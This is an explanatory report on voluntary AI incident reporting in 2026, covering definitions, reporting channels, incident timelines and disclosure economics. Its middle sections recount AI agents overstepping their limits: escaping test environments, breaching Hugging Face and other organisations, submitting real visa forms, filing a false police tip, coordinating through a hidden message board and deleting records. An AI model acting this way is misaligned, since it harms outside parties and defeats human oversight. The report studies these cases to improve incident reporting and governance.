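# Voluntary Incident and Capability Reporting by AI Developers: Handling Incomplete, Provisional and Revised Data

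## What voluntary reporting by AI developers is, and which channels exist

In voluntary incident and capability reporting, companies that build AI systems tell a central body what went wrong, what nearly went wrong and what their models can do, although no law requires them to. Most reporters are developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time, but firms that test these models or run them for customers can also report. The receiving body may be a government agency, an industry association or an independent exchange.

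An incident report describes an event, including when it happened, how it unfolded and what effects it had. For example, it might describe how an agent (an AI system that takes actions by itself, such as browsing websites or running code) left its test environment. Capability data are measurements, such as a model's score on an evaluation or the length of task it completes. Both can be wrong when first reported, because engineers may not have read all the logs yet and a test may turn out to contain faulty questions.

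Reporting is voluntary when the law does not require it, but developers can still face considerable pressure to report. According to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026), the leaders of the Super Intelligence Force, a White House task force on advanced AI, warned companies in October 2026 that they would not tolerate delayed notification. Yet the force discussed no new laws or rules at its first formal meeting, held the same week. A legal analysis in the National Law Review describes a slower form of pressure, in which voluntary federal practices are likely to become the benchmark for judging whether a developer acted reasonably, and their definitions will appear in contracts and insurance questionnaires.

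A report is provisional as long as its author expects to change it. The clearest case is the first notice, filed before the facts are settled, because finding out that something happened takes less time than finding out why. The Frontier Model Forum, the industry association of the leading developers, argues in *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) that deadlines that assume a finished root-cause analysis will either produce premature, unreliable reports or overburden the reporters. The Forum's members have an interest in longer deadlines, but the point about unfinished analysis is still valid.

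A revisable record is one that the receiving body can change openly after publication. A record may be revised because of new information, an error or, less obviously, a changed definition. If a register broadens its definition of an incident, its count for an earlier year can rise even without new information about that year.

Official statistics offer the most developed model for publishing numbers that will change. For the monthly US payroll figure, the Bureau of Labor Statistics defines the population as the payroll jobs of non-farm employers and asks a sample of those employers the same questions about the same pay period each month. It publishes a first estimate before all the answers have arrived, revises it in each of the next two months as late answers come in, and once a year adjusts the series to records that cover nearly every employer. Because the bureau announces the timetable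 in advance, readers of the first figure know when a better one is due. They can also look at earlier vintages (the data as they stood on given dates) to see how far such figures usually move.

Nobody has an equivalent list for AI incidents that could be used to draw a sample or work out who has not replied. The main registers also differ on what belongs on such a list.

### What counts as an incident

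The AI Incident Database is a public collection of cases. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, wrote its definition of an AI incident for governments and for common reporting. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares the database's and the OECD's definitions with several others and finds that they disagree on whether harm must have occurred. On 16 October 2026, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published another definition in *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*, a set of ten voluntary practices it wrote with the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA).

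| Definition | What has to happen | Near misses |
|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | Someone alleges harm, or near harm, to people, property or the environment and implicates an AI system | Count as incidents |
| OECD | The development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads, directly or indirectly, to injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of rights, or harm to property, communities or the environment | Fall outside the definition |
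| US agencies: "control incident" | An agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise limits its operator set to define the task or to ensure human oversight | Have their own term, "control near-miss" |

The wording of each definition affects which events count. The word "alleged" lets the database list a case before anyone has proved it. The OECD requires one of its listed harms, but the AI system may have contributed to it only indirectly. The US agencies' definition depends on the operator's explicit or implicit limits rather than on harm. They define a control near-miss as an event that did not become an incident but posed a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

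The most important word in the American definition is "uninstructed", which NIST and its partners use for an action that neither the operator nor any adversarial source directed the agent to take. If an attacker hides commands in a web page and the agent obeys them (a prompt injection), the action counts as instructed, even though the operator never wanted it. The same applies to a model in which someone has deliberately planted a backdoor. According to the National Law Review, a system or its information is the target in ordinary cybersecurity, whereas the AI system is the source in a control incident. An event can be both, as when an agent breaks into another company's computers. A control incident can also involve no hacking, and the agencies' examples include unauthorised financial transactions and unauthorised communications with outsiders.

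The term "super intelligence" in the document's title means artificial intelligence and does not imply a higher level of capability. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* reports that a recent executive order tells US agencies to call artificial intelligence "super intelligence", or SI, in official communications and non-statutory documents. This is probably the order of 29 September 2026, "Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence", mentioned in ExecutiveGov's *DOJ Stands Up Task Force to Counter AI Misuse*. The Key Practices define an "SI agent" as a system that interacts with an environment, receives information and acts autonomously towards a specified goal, which describes the agents already in use in 2026.

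One episode shows why the definition matters. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) reports that Anthropic was testing a model by having it fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the practice copy failed to load, the model went to the State Department's live website and submitted the real form instead. The department received 20 incomplete visa applications this way in May and August. It processed none of them and denied that its systems had been compromised. Anthropic itself reported the matter to the government.

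This is hard to count as an incident under the OECD's definition, because there is no evidence of any of the listed harms. The AI Incident Database might include it if its editors consider the incomplete applications a near harm. The case is much stronger under the agencies' definition, because the operator had confined the task to a practice environment, the model left it without instruction, and harm to anyone outside the developer is not required. Hoefer cautiously agrees. It is still unclear whether the event was "significant", and a receiving body would need a rule for deciding that.

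If a stranger had planted text telling the model to use the live site, the State Department would have received the same 20 applications, but the agencies' definition would not have covered them.

It is also unclear whether this was one incident, for the single underlying failure, or 20, for the separate filings. Sidhu and colleagues list this among the field's open problems, because nobody has settled when an incident begins and ends, or whether repeats of the same failure count once or many times. Until a register publishes its counting rule, readers cannot reliably compare its annual total with any other register's.

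Legal definitions also differ, so a developer may report an incident to one government when another doesn't require a report. GovAI, an AI governance think tank, describes one such case in its brief *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*. OpenAI's agents breached Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. California officials said the breach fell below the state's mandatory reporting threshold, but OpenAI notified the EU authorities.

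A working definition has to cover both traditions. An incident is therefore an event in which an AI system caused harm or crossed a limit its operator had set. A near miss is an event that could foreseeably have become an incident but did not. "Control incident" is best reserved for the narrower sense the agencies use.

### Sharing, reporting and responding

The Frontier Model Forum distinguishes "information sharing", "incident reporting" and "incident response" by timing, direction and purpose, though people often use the terms interchangeably.

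Information sharing is a continuing, multi-way exchange of findings that may help prevent future problems. It needs no triggering event and depends heavily on trust. Incident reporting starts with a specific event that meets set criteria, and the information flows one way, from the company to a designated authority. Incident response is the real-time work of containing the event and recovering from it, done mainly by the developer's own technical, legal and security teams.

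In the visa case, stopping the model would count as response, and telling the government was reporting. Warning other developers that an agent may look for the live version of a page that fails to load would count as information sharing.

Voluntary incident reporting fits this scheme awkwardly. The Forum describes reporting as generally driven by compliance and mentions voluntary reporting only in passing. Like other incident reports, a voluntary report describes an event and goes to an authority, but it depends on the trust that the Forum associates with sharing, because the developer can decline to report.

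The disagreement is over how near misses should be reported. The Forum would have developers share them mostly through voluntary channels, arguing that broad reporting duties would bury serious signals under trivial ones. The US agencies invite developers to report near misses to government voluntarily, while GovAI would make reporting them compulsory. The Forum represents firms that such a duty would bind, so its preference for narrow duties is unsurprising. But its complaint about vague definitions is fair, because two honest developers could interpret "significant" differently and report different things.

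### The channels in late 2026

Five routes were open or in preparation in the last months of 2026:

- The Frontier Model Forum agreement, signed in March 2025, lets Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI share information with one another about vulnerabilities, threats and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm.
- The NIST and NSA channel invites developers to send voluntary reports of control incidents and near misses to a specialised centre at each agency, after they have made any report that the law requires.
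- The White House task force's planned process, which Under Secretary of War Emil Michael is designing, should give federal officials early warning of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (attempts to get round a model's safeguards).
- The proposed Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE), from an alliance of more than 120 technology organisations around the chipmaker NVIDIA, would take confidential reports of security incidents and near misses under independent governance.
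- Firms' own publications, such as Anthropic's account of the visa applications, go straight to the public with no receiving body in between.

These routes are at very different stages. The Frontier Model Forum's agreement is the oldest, but as of May 2026 the Forum still described the sharing as a pilot among its members. It planned to bring in other developers and explore exchanges with governments. The agreement's categories do not include incidents as such. A control incident would presumably be shared as evidence of a vulnerability or a worrying capability, since "model autonomy" is one of the Forum's examples.

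The NIST and NSA channel has formally existed since 16 October. On 2 November, NIST published *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), a report on a workshop held in May with more than 400 participants. The report lists incident information sharing among the areas for future work, and MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, notes that NIST's road map sets no deadlines. Developers can therefore report now, but the guidance on what technical evidence to send is still to come.

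The task force adopted its charter on 15 October, which began a 120-day period, ending on 12 February 2027, for settling how the government should handle AI. Michael spoke of progress on national standards for developers to report safety incidents at a meeting on 12 November, according to CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks*, but that is still some way short of a working process. SAFE was at an even earlier stage when its backers announced it on 4 August, with draft principles and an open request for proposals, as Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing* (2026) reported.

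Firms can publish without such preparation. In November, the evaluation company Trajectory Labs and the research organisation Epoch AI each published an account of agents that had probed Epoch's live website during an October test. No regulator required either account, as Neely (2026) points out in *Incident reports as the practical AI regulator*. But each firm decides what such an account contains, so the accounts do not form a dataset.

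Two related schemes are easy to confuse with these. On 9 November, CISA released an updated form for reporting cyber incidents, which organisations other than federal civilian agencies may use voluntarily. A separate mandatory rule for critical infrastructure was still awaiting White House review two days later, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Updates Cyber Incident Reporting Form*. The form suits an agent's break-in at another company far better than it suits the visa applications, which involved no intrusion. The other scheme is a voluntary international pilot for AI incident reporting, which Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, proposed on 28 October at a meeting of 22 countries and the European Commission, according to CNA's *Interested parties, countries can come together to launch AI incident reporting pilot*. Participants would first agree on common incident categories and what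 information to share.

### How public databases differ

Public incident databases depend on what outsiders can see. The OECD's AI Incidents Monitor searches reputable news media for reports of harm. The AI Incident Database and the AIAAIC Repository also accept submissions from anyone, and the AI Incident Database encourages them with a leaderboard of submitters. AIAAIC's definition requires that an event has become public.

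Classification is also uneven. The AI Incident Database hosts several schemes for sorting cases by cause or harm, but Sidhu and colleagues found that none covers the full collection. One scheme marks each label as "known" or "potential", which is a modest but useful way to record that a classification may change.

This method catches harm when the people affected complain or journalists write about it. It is poorly suited to events inside a developer's test environment. The visa applications could hardly have entered such a database before Anthropic disclosed them in October, months after the first filing.

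Developers can miss incidents, though. Sidhu and colleagues cite an analysis of failures in generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of the incidents. When harm is spread thinly over many users, the developer may not learn of it until someone outside reports it.

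## Start from the record: how the incidents of 2026 came to light

In several of the 2026 incidents, outsiders noticed or published the event before the developer did. Four dates show how each case came to light: when the event happened, when the developer detected it, when the developer notified the affected party or a government, and when someone published it. The reporting delay is the time from the event to the notification. It depends on the developer's monitoring until the event is detected, and then on how quickly the developer investigates and how willing it is to tell anyone.

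The table covers nine cases in which a developer's AI models reached people or systems outside the company. Dates are in 2026 unless marked otherwise, and a dash means the accounts discussed below give no date or name.

| Case | Occurrence | Detection by developer | Notice to affected party | Publication | First to publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face breach (OpenAI) | 11–13 July | 19 July | 20 July | 16 July | Hugging Face, without knowing the culprit |
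| Three organisations breached (Anthropic) | April for the earliest | 24 July | From 27 July | 30 July | Anthropic |
| Fourth organisation breached (Anthropic) | January | August | By 9 September | 9 September | Anthropic |
| State Department visa forms (Anthropic) | August 2025 and May 2026 | Late September | 8 October | 9 October | Anthropic, without naming the agency |
| False tip to Philadelphia police (Anthropic) | 18 July | 28 September | 7 October | 9 October | Philadelphia police, hours before Anthropic |
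| Australian Medicare portal (OpenAI) | June | August | Mid-September | — | — |
| German wiki (OpenAI) | Spring | — | — | Early September | Reuters |
| RubyGems, a software repository (OpenAI) | — | — | — | By 16 September | Third parties |
| Three companies breached in a Gemini test (Google) | May | — | — | About September | — |

The Philadelphia dates are the most reliable. They come from a police statement that Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip* quotes at length, although the police got the detection date from Anthropic. The 72 days reported in the press run from 18 July to 28 September.

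The Australian dates are less certain. UA.News' *Australia to consider mandatory reporting of AI incidents*, relaying The Guardian, reports that an OpenAI agent accessed data at Services Australia, the agency behind the portal, in June, that OpenAI learned of it in August, and that the government heard in mid-September, but it gives no exact dates. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* puts the time from breach to notice at 84 days. It is an opinion piece by an executive of the security vendor Mitiga, who does not give the two dates behind the figure. The figure fits the Guardian's account, since 84 days before 15 September is 23 June, but that is weaker evidence than confirmation from OpenAI or the Australian government would be.

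PJ Media's *AI Filed 20 Visa Applications. Trump's White House Wants Answers* (2026) cites a State Department official who dated 19 of the visa forms to August 2025 and the last to May 2026. Hoefer mentions May and August without a year, which suggests the summer of 2026. PJ Media is a partisan outlet, but it attributes its dates to the department. It also notes that Anthropic's report never named the agency that received the practice form, and that the department supplied the visa numbers separately. So Anthropic's report alone would not have been enough to identify the case.

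We know least about the incidents in the last three rows. According to a Reuters story in The Standard, OpenAI officials knew that the company's agents had taken over a dormant German wiki but chose not to disclose it, and later said it was not a security incident. OpenAI acknowledged the RubyGems intrusion only after third parties reported it. Our source for the Google case is the TechRadar article, according to which Google took roughly four months to confirm the incident. The article doesn't say when Google first knew.

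### Where the time went

Six of the cases have enough dates to divide the delay into parts. Where a source gives only a month, the table shows the shortest and longest delays that the month allows. The Australian row assumes that notice came on 15 September and that the count of 84 days is right.

| Case | Before detection | From detection to notice | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 8 days | 1 day | 9 days |
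| Anthropic's earliest April breach | 85–114 days | 3 days | 88–117 days |
| Anthropic's January breach | 6–8 months | Under 6 weeks | 6–8 months |
| Visa forms, first batch | 13–14 months | 8–17 days | 13–14 months |
| Philadelphia | 72 days | 9 days | 81 days |
| Australia | 39–69 days | 15–45 days | 84 days |

Most of the delay came before detection, with Australia as a possible exception. Philadelphia's police called the "two-month delay in detecting and reporting" unacceptable, but they would still have waited 72 days if Anthropic had phoned them on the day it found the tip. More frequent log reviews could shorten that wait, whereas a deadline that starts at detection can't. The reviews could also stop the behaviour sooner, since Anthropic told the police that it shut down the automated test behind the tip only after discovering it in September.

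In the Australian case, even if OpenAI learned of the access on the last day of August, it took about two weeks to tell the government, longer than Anthropic took in Philadelphia. The published dates do not show whether OpenAI spent that time investigating or deciding whether to report.

Press reports of delays can confuse private notice with publication. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*, citing the Wall Street Journal, put the delay at roughly ten days. By OpenAI's own dates, the private notice came nine days after the breach began, and the public statement came ten days after. The difference is only one day here, but in the German wiki case only the publication has a date.

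Evidence can also be lost during long delays. The Mitiga executive says organisations typically keep audit logs for 90 days. On that assumption, Philadelphia and Australia were notified roughly a week before their logs would have expired. The organisation breached in January would have lost its logs months before Anthropic contacted it, unless it kept them for longer than usual.

### How the account of the Hugging Face breach changed

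Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, was a first notice. The company had contained an intrusion into its systems and found that the intruder had reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. It was still checking whether customer or partner data had been affected. It knew that an autonomous agent system had carried out the attack, but stated clearly that it did not know which model powered the system. It suggested either a commercially hosted model whose safeguards someone had bypassed or an unrestricted open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, but both guesses were wrong.

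On 17 July, six days after its own agents had begun the breach, OpenAI asked Hugging Face, as a worried customer, whether any OpenAI data had been affected. Two days later, an internal alert led OpenAI to investigate some of its test agents, and it found Hugging Face credentials among their files. OpenAI sent these to Hugging Face on 20 July, and Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them while responding to the breach. This led the companies to conclude that they were probably investigating the same event.

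The next day, in what it called a preliminary statement, OpenAI (2026) said that GPT-5.6 Sol and "an even more capable pre-release model" had broken into Hugging Face during an internal test of their hacking ability, looking for the test's solutions. Hugging Face had meanwhile reported the intrusion to law enforcement, and The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* noted that it was unclear whether the company would withdraw the complaint. A first notice can lead to steps like this before anyone knows who was responsible.

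OpenAI then added dated updates above the original text. On 28 July it explained that the "pre-release model" was a research prototype that it had never intended to release. It also expanded the list of those affected, because its models had used four accounts on four other services during the incident. OpenAI left the original wording in place, so readers can compare it with the updates.

Hugging Face was also revising its account. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, a personal blog, lists a technical reconstruction on 27 July, with a detailed timeline and findings about customer content, and later corrections to the length of the attack and the description of the datasets. On 30 July the company also corrected its statements about third parties to make clear that the maintainers of ExploitGym, the test OpenAI was running, had taken no part in OpenAI's use of it.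 This last correction probably mattered most to the people concerned, since the earlier version could have cast suspicion on bystanders.

OpenAI made the largest addition to the record on 26 August, when it published a technical report that moved the earliest reported events back to May. Around 26 May, an internal team saw agents leaving messages for one another and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a monitoring alert led responders to similar activity, but on-call staff advised that the test did not need to be stopped. On 5 July, responders found that agents had taken administrator-level control of an internal system. OpenAI took that system offline and resumed its cybersecurity tests on 7 July, four days before the breach of Hugging Face began.

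The July statement mentioned none of these warnings. OpenAI now conceded that some of them could have triggered an earlier response. The eight-day delay before detection in the table above is right for the breach itself, but staff had seen signs of the underlying behaviour more than six weeks before the breach. A report form with only a "date of detection" field would not distinguish between these two dates.

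Two independent research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, published a 91-page analysis on the same day. It concentrated on how the agents had collaborated through a hidden message board, which OpenAI had first disclosed at a security conference on 5 August. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI had asked them to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July. All three earlier warnings fell outside those dates, so the analysis provides no independent check on OpenAI's account of them.

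Accounts differ on when OpenAI first contacted Hugging Face. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, gives 16 July, based on the August conference talk, whereas the technical report gives 17 July. The one-day difference is unimportant, but if a register recorded only the date and not its source, readers could not explain the discrepancy.

### What Anthropic found when it searched its logs

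OpenAI's July statement prompted Anthropic to check its own records. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company began the check on 23 July and stopped all its cybersecurity tests the same day. By the next day it had found three incidents among 141,006 test runs. In each, a model that was supposed to be sealed off from the internet had broken into the real systems of an outside organisation. The two organisations that Anthropic could reach at first had not noticed the break-ins.

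In a letter published by Rep. Casar's office, members of Congress asked whether staff at Anthropic, or at its testing partner Irregular, had observed unusual activity before 23 July. They complained that Anthropic's reply to their first letter had not addressed this. Anthropic had already written that neither company knew the test machines were connected to the internet. That is a narrower claim than saying nobody saw unusual activity, because someone can see odd traffic without understanding the cause. The detection date of 24 July is therefore best read as the day Anthropic recognised the incidents.

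The July search was quick but missed a case. In its assessment of 9 September, Anthropic explained that it had used an AI agent to find the relevant transcripts (the records of what a model wrote and did), and that the agent had overlooked a set in which the model had internet access. Staff came across these transcripts in August while gathering material for a planned outside investigation by METR, and found the January breach in them.

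Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, roughly 3,400 times as many as in July. An initial scan for signs of internet access narrowed these to 9.2 million, which Anthropic's model Claude reviewed. Claude found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity. That is fairly good evidence that Anthropic's logs from these tests contain few more breaches of this kind, although a model reviewer can miss incidents. When Anthropic tried some new monitors on the old incidents, they missed one because they accepted the written reasoning of the model involved, which treated everything as a simulation. The large search did find that incident, but it could still have missed a similar one.

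The September assessment also changed the explanation. In July, Anthropic had described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment, meaning the models' tendency to act as their developers intend. The models had been told that they were in a simulation, and their written reasoning suggested that they believed it. By September, Anthropic had concluded that this reasoning was biased because it dismissed considerable evidence that the systems were real. The company regretted basing such strong claims on the models' own statements. It also disclosed that the model had deleted records in one incident, which the July post does not mention.

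The TechRadar article, written after mid-October, still says that Anthropic mainly blamed operational failures. Someone who had read nothing after the July post would think the same.

The October results differed because Anthropic had widened its search to include tests that deliberately gave models internet access, as well as less serious cases. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic's Claude AI carried out unintended actions on US govt websites* that the company described four types of unintended behaviour, including submitting forms and getting round restrictions on public data. The visa forms and the Philadelphia tip were among these cases. They don't contradict the September result, which concerned only incidents as severe as the four breaches.

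The tip also shows why such cases are hard to find. According to The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*, the model's task was to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. Its instructions forbade logging in, creating accounts and entering personal data, but not submitting forms, so a search for broken rules could easily have missed the tip. The police were also unlikely to notice it because their spam filter had caught it.

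Anthropic encouraged other developers to run similar reviews. Google and Meta also disclosed cases between July and October, but it is unclear whether they had searched their logs for the same reason. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) notes that on 4 August the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, also reported unauthorised actions by an Anthropic model during the institute's own testing.

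Every dated publication in the first table falls between 16 July and 9 October 2026, but the events go back to August 2025. A chart by publication date would show a sudden wave of incidents in summer 2026, partly because companies had started these searches.

### How many incidents there were

The Mitiga executive counts roughly 30 accounts disclosed by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta between July and October. He thinks the true number is most likely over 80, based on his tally of the firms' reports and other documented instances. He does not explain what he counts as one instance, and his company sells security services, so the estimate needs checking.

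The first figure is plausible. Anthropic's posts and the coverage of them describe at least eight cases: the four breaches, the police tip, the practice form and two in which a model drew data from government sites in ways their owners hadn't intended. Engadget's *Anthropic says its AI agents tried to break into government websites* describes those last two and adds that OpenAI admitted in September that its agents had meddled with sites of the Commerce Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission. If that admission counts as one case, OpenAI has five, the others being Hugging Face, Australia, the wiki and RubyGems. On 16 September OpenAI also published six reports of unexpected model behaviour, which it called an initial set and not a full account. Adding those six and Google's test brings the total to 20. Some of the six may overlap with OpenAI's other cases, and the total leaves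 out Meta's.

The figure of 80 depends heavily on how incidents are counted. Counting each visa application separately raises the total from 20 to 39. One of Anthropic's breaches involved a harmful software package that ran on 15 outside systems, and counting each system separately raises the total to 53, with no new events. The executive may have found cases that the firms never described, but he could have reached 80 without them.

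A table of known cases cannot show how many remain unknown. These cases are on record because a victim noticed something, a journalist found out or a developer searched its logs. A developer may have contributed no cases because it searched thoroughly and found nothing, or because it never searched.

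## Work out why firms report or stay silent, and how this differs from official statistics

An incident is recorded only if the developer finds it and then decides to report it. Both steps have disadvantages for the developer, and even a firm that would report everything it found may have financial reasons not to look for incidents.

### Whether to report a known incident

Suppose a firm has found an incident that no outsider knows about. Reporting it costs the firm R, which covers legal exposure, bad press, staff time and lost customers. Staying silent costs nothing unless the incident comes out some other way, and q is the chance that it does. In that case the firm pays a larger cost, S, because people blame it for the silence as well as for the event. A firm that wants to keep its expected costs low reports when

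R < q × S

Suppose q is 0.2 and S is 30, in any unit of money. Silence costs the firm 6 on average (0.2 × 30), so it reports only if the cost of reporting, R, is less than 6. If R is 10, the firm stays silent. If a safe harbour (a legal promise not to use a good-faith report against the reporter, or to reduce the penalty) cuts R to 5, the firm reports. With R still at 10, a government could also get the firm to report by raising q above one third or S above 50.

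Outside testing is one way to raise q. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute ran agents built on Anthropic and OpenAI models with internet access. *Deviant Machines* (Lemieux and Abouzeid, 2026) reports that the agents took 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the 122 runs. The developers had no say in whether those actions became known.

OpenAI's conduct in 2026 roughly fits the formula. When it found Hugging Face credentials among its agents' files, Hugging Face was already investigating and had published a notice, so q was probably close to 1. At q = 0.9 the threshold would be 27, and OpenAI told Hugging Face within a day. Hardly anyone was watching the dormant German wiki, and OpenAI's officials did not disclose that case. Two cases can't confirm a formula, and the staff who contacted Hugging Face may simply have thought it was right. OpenAI later said the wiki case was not a security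 incident, which also suggests that the formula is incomplete, because a firm weighs these costs only for events it regards as reportable.

For a near miss, q can be very small because no outsider was affected. If q is 0.01 and S is 10, the firm reports only when reporting costs less than 0.1. Firms will therefore report few near misses out of fear of exposure, and a receiving body that wants these reports has to make reporting cost almost nothing or give firms something in return.

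Aviation is the usual model for voluntary reporting, but pilots probably face a higher q (the chance that an incident comes to light without a report) than AI developers do. In CircleID's *Safe for Whom?*, the pilot Gabriel Accascina describes how he once clipped the corner of controlled airspace and reported himself to NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System, which protected his identity and gave him limited immunity. A reader's comment below the essay argues that air traffic controllers can see an aircraft without any report, while the public knew nothing of the AI incidents until the providers chose to speak. The claim about AI incidents is too sweeping, since Hugging Face detected its own breach and Reuters revealed the wiki case. Still, if q is lower for developers, immunity that works for pilots may be too weak for them.

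### Whether to look for incidents

A firm can also avoid the reporting decision by never learning of the incident. Let p be the chance that its logs contain one, C the cost of a search, and U the cost if an incident that the firm did not know about comes out. U is usually smaller than S because people tend to blame ignorance less than concealment. Let B be the benefit of finding an incident and fixing its cause. If a search finds every incident, and unknown incidents come out as often as known ones, the expected costs are:

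Searching: C + p × (the smaller of R and q × S) − p × B

Not searching: p × q × U

If p is 0.5, C is 1, U is 20, B is zero and the safe harbour still cuts R to 5, searching costs the firm 3.5 (1 + 0.5 × 5) and not searching costs it 2 (0.5 × 0.2 × 20). The firm therefore doesn't search. It would report an incident it knew about, but it will learn of one only by accident.

The firm would search instead if B, the benefit of finding and fixing an incident, were above 3. Before counting that benefit, searching leaves the firm 1.5 worse off than not searching. The firm has only a 50% chance of finding an incident, so B has to be more than twice 1.5. The benefit might come from stopping an agent before it enters another company's systems, or from repairing a test that has been giving wrong results.

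| Conditions | Reports a known incident? | Cost of searching | Cost of not searching | Searches? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safe harbour (R = 10) | No | 4 | 2 | No |
| Safe harbour (R = 5) | Yes | 3.5 | 2 | No |
| Safe harbour, and a benefit of 4 per incident fixed | Yes | 1.5 | 2 | Yes |
| No safe harbour, but q doubles to 0.4 | Yes | 6 | 4 | No |
| Safe harbour, and q doubles to 0.4 | Yes | 3.5 | 4 | Yes |

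The last two rows show that better outside detection can make a firm report what it knows but still leave it unwilling to search. Combining better detection with the safe harbour leads the firm to do both. A safe harbour alone could also do this, but only by bringing R below 2, a much larger cut than is needed to get a firm to report what it already knows.

Stronger suspicion of an incident doesn't by itself make searching worthwhile. With the safe harbour and q at 0.2, each incident the firm finds costs 5 to report, while each one it leaves undiscovered costs 4 on average (0.2 × 20). Searching therefore costs more however likely an incident is. Even a law that punished ignorance as heavily as silence, raising U to 30, would fall just short of making the firm search, because not searching would cost 3 and searching 3.5.

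Anthropic did search, on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI's statement about Hugging Face. That statement probably raised both q and U for every other developer, since journalists and members of Congress were now asking questions and a firm that ignored a rival's warning would have little excuse. Anthropic was also still running tests of the same kind, so it could benefit from finding a fault. The published record does not show which consideration mattered most, or whether anyone at the company reasoned this way. Real searches are also worth less than in the example because they miss things, as Anthropic's did in July.

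### Why silence survives

Economists have a well-known argument that sellers will disclose bad news without any law or safe harbour. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, illustrates it with boxes of apples. Buyers can see that a box holds at most 100 apples, and they know that the seller knows the exact number. The seller may keep quiet but may not lie. If the label is blank, buyers conclude that the box is empty, because a seller with three apples would have written "at least three". If the seller writes "at least six", they conclude that there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have claimed seven. Since buyers assume the lowest number consistent with the label, the seller does best by stating the true number. Milgrom (1979), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached the same conclusion about salesmen, whose customers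 treat anything withheld as unfavourable to the product.

For AI incidents the order is reversed, because fewer is better. Suppose customers think a developer's logs could contain up to 100 incidents. They would assume that any silent firm had 100, so a firm with 60 would gain by disclosing its count. Customers would then think worse of the firms still silent, and a firm with 90 would disclose too. Economists call this process unravelling, and it ends with every firm disclosing except perhaps the worst, whose silence identifies it.

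Grossman's conditions fit AI developers poorly. He assumes that anyone can check a seller's statement afterwards for free. An outsider can often check a single reported incident, because the affected organisation may have its own logs. But checking that there were no other incidents would mean reading the developer's records. Grossman also assumes that disclosure costs almost nothing, whereas R can be large.

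Grossman's answer for qualities that buyers can't check is a warranty. A car's construction is hard to verify, but a breakdown is obvious, so the seller can offer a warranty against breakdowns and buyers can distrust anyone who offers less than a full one. A developer could likewise promise to compensate any organisation that its agents break into. But the victim has to notice the break-in, and the first two organisations that Anthropic contacted in July had not. A full warranty may also be unaffordable. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic warned in the prospectus for its share offering that the insurance industry as a whole might lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

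The condition that most clearly fails is that buyers know the seller has the information. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, offered two theories of why managers withhold information even when releasing it would not change the firm's future earnings. The more relevant one here is that investors are unsure what a manager knows. If some managers have no news, investors can't assume that every silent manager is hiding the worst, so managers with bad news can stay silent too.

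For example, suppose a developer's logs may show damage of 0, 12 or 48, each equally likely, and investors mark the firm down by the damage they expect. Half of all developers have searched their logs, but outsiders don't know which ones. Developers that find 0 or 12 disclose it with proof, and those that find 48 stay silent. The silent group is therefore the half that never searched, with average damage of 20, plus the sixth of all developers that found 48. Investors expect damage of 27 from a silent firm, so a firm that found 48 reduces its markdown by 21 by staying silent.

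If nine in ten developers had searched, investors would expect 41 from a silent firm and the saving would shrink to 7. If all had searched, and investors knew it, the saving would disappear and Grossman's result would hold again. A receiving body can therefore put pressure on silent firms, even before it receives any incident reports, by establishing who has searched, how recently and how widely. Anthropic's published count of the transcripts it searched is an example of this information, which a receiving body should also request from developers that report nothing.

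Disclosure models of this kind usually predict that firms volunteer only good news, yet in the summer of 2026 developers announced their own break-ins. *Random Disclosure Costs* (2026) offers a possible explanation. It finds that uncertainty about the cost of disclosure, rather than just its level, can lead firms to disclose bad news systematically. Outsiders can't tell what lawsuits, lost contracts or letters from Congress a report will bring a developer. But the result is purely theoretical, and the 2026 disclosures may have simpler causes. For example, the victims may have already known.

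Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, considered an authority that can punish harmful acts but catches only some of them. They found two advantages in letting people report themselves. The authority doesn't have to spend effort catching those who do, and those people face a certain penalty instead of an uncertain one.

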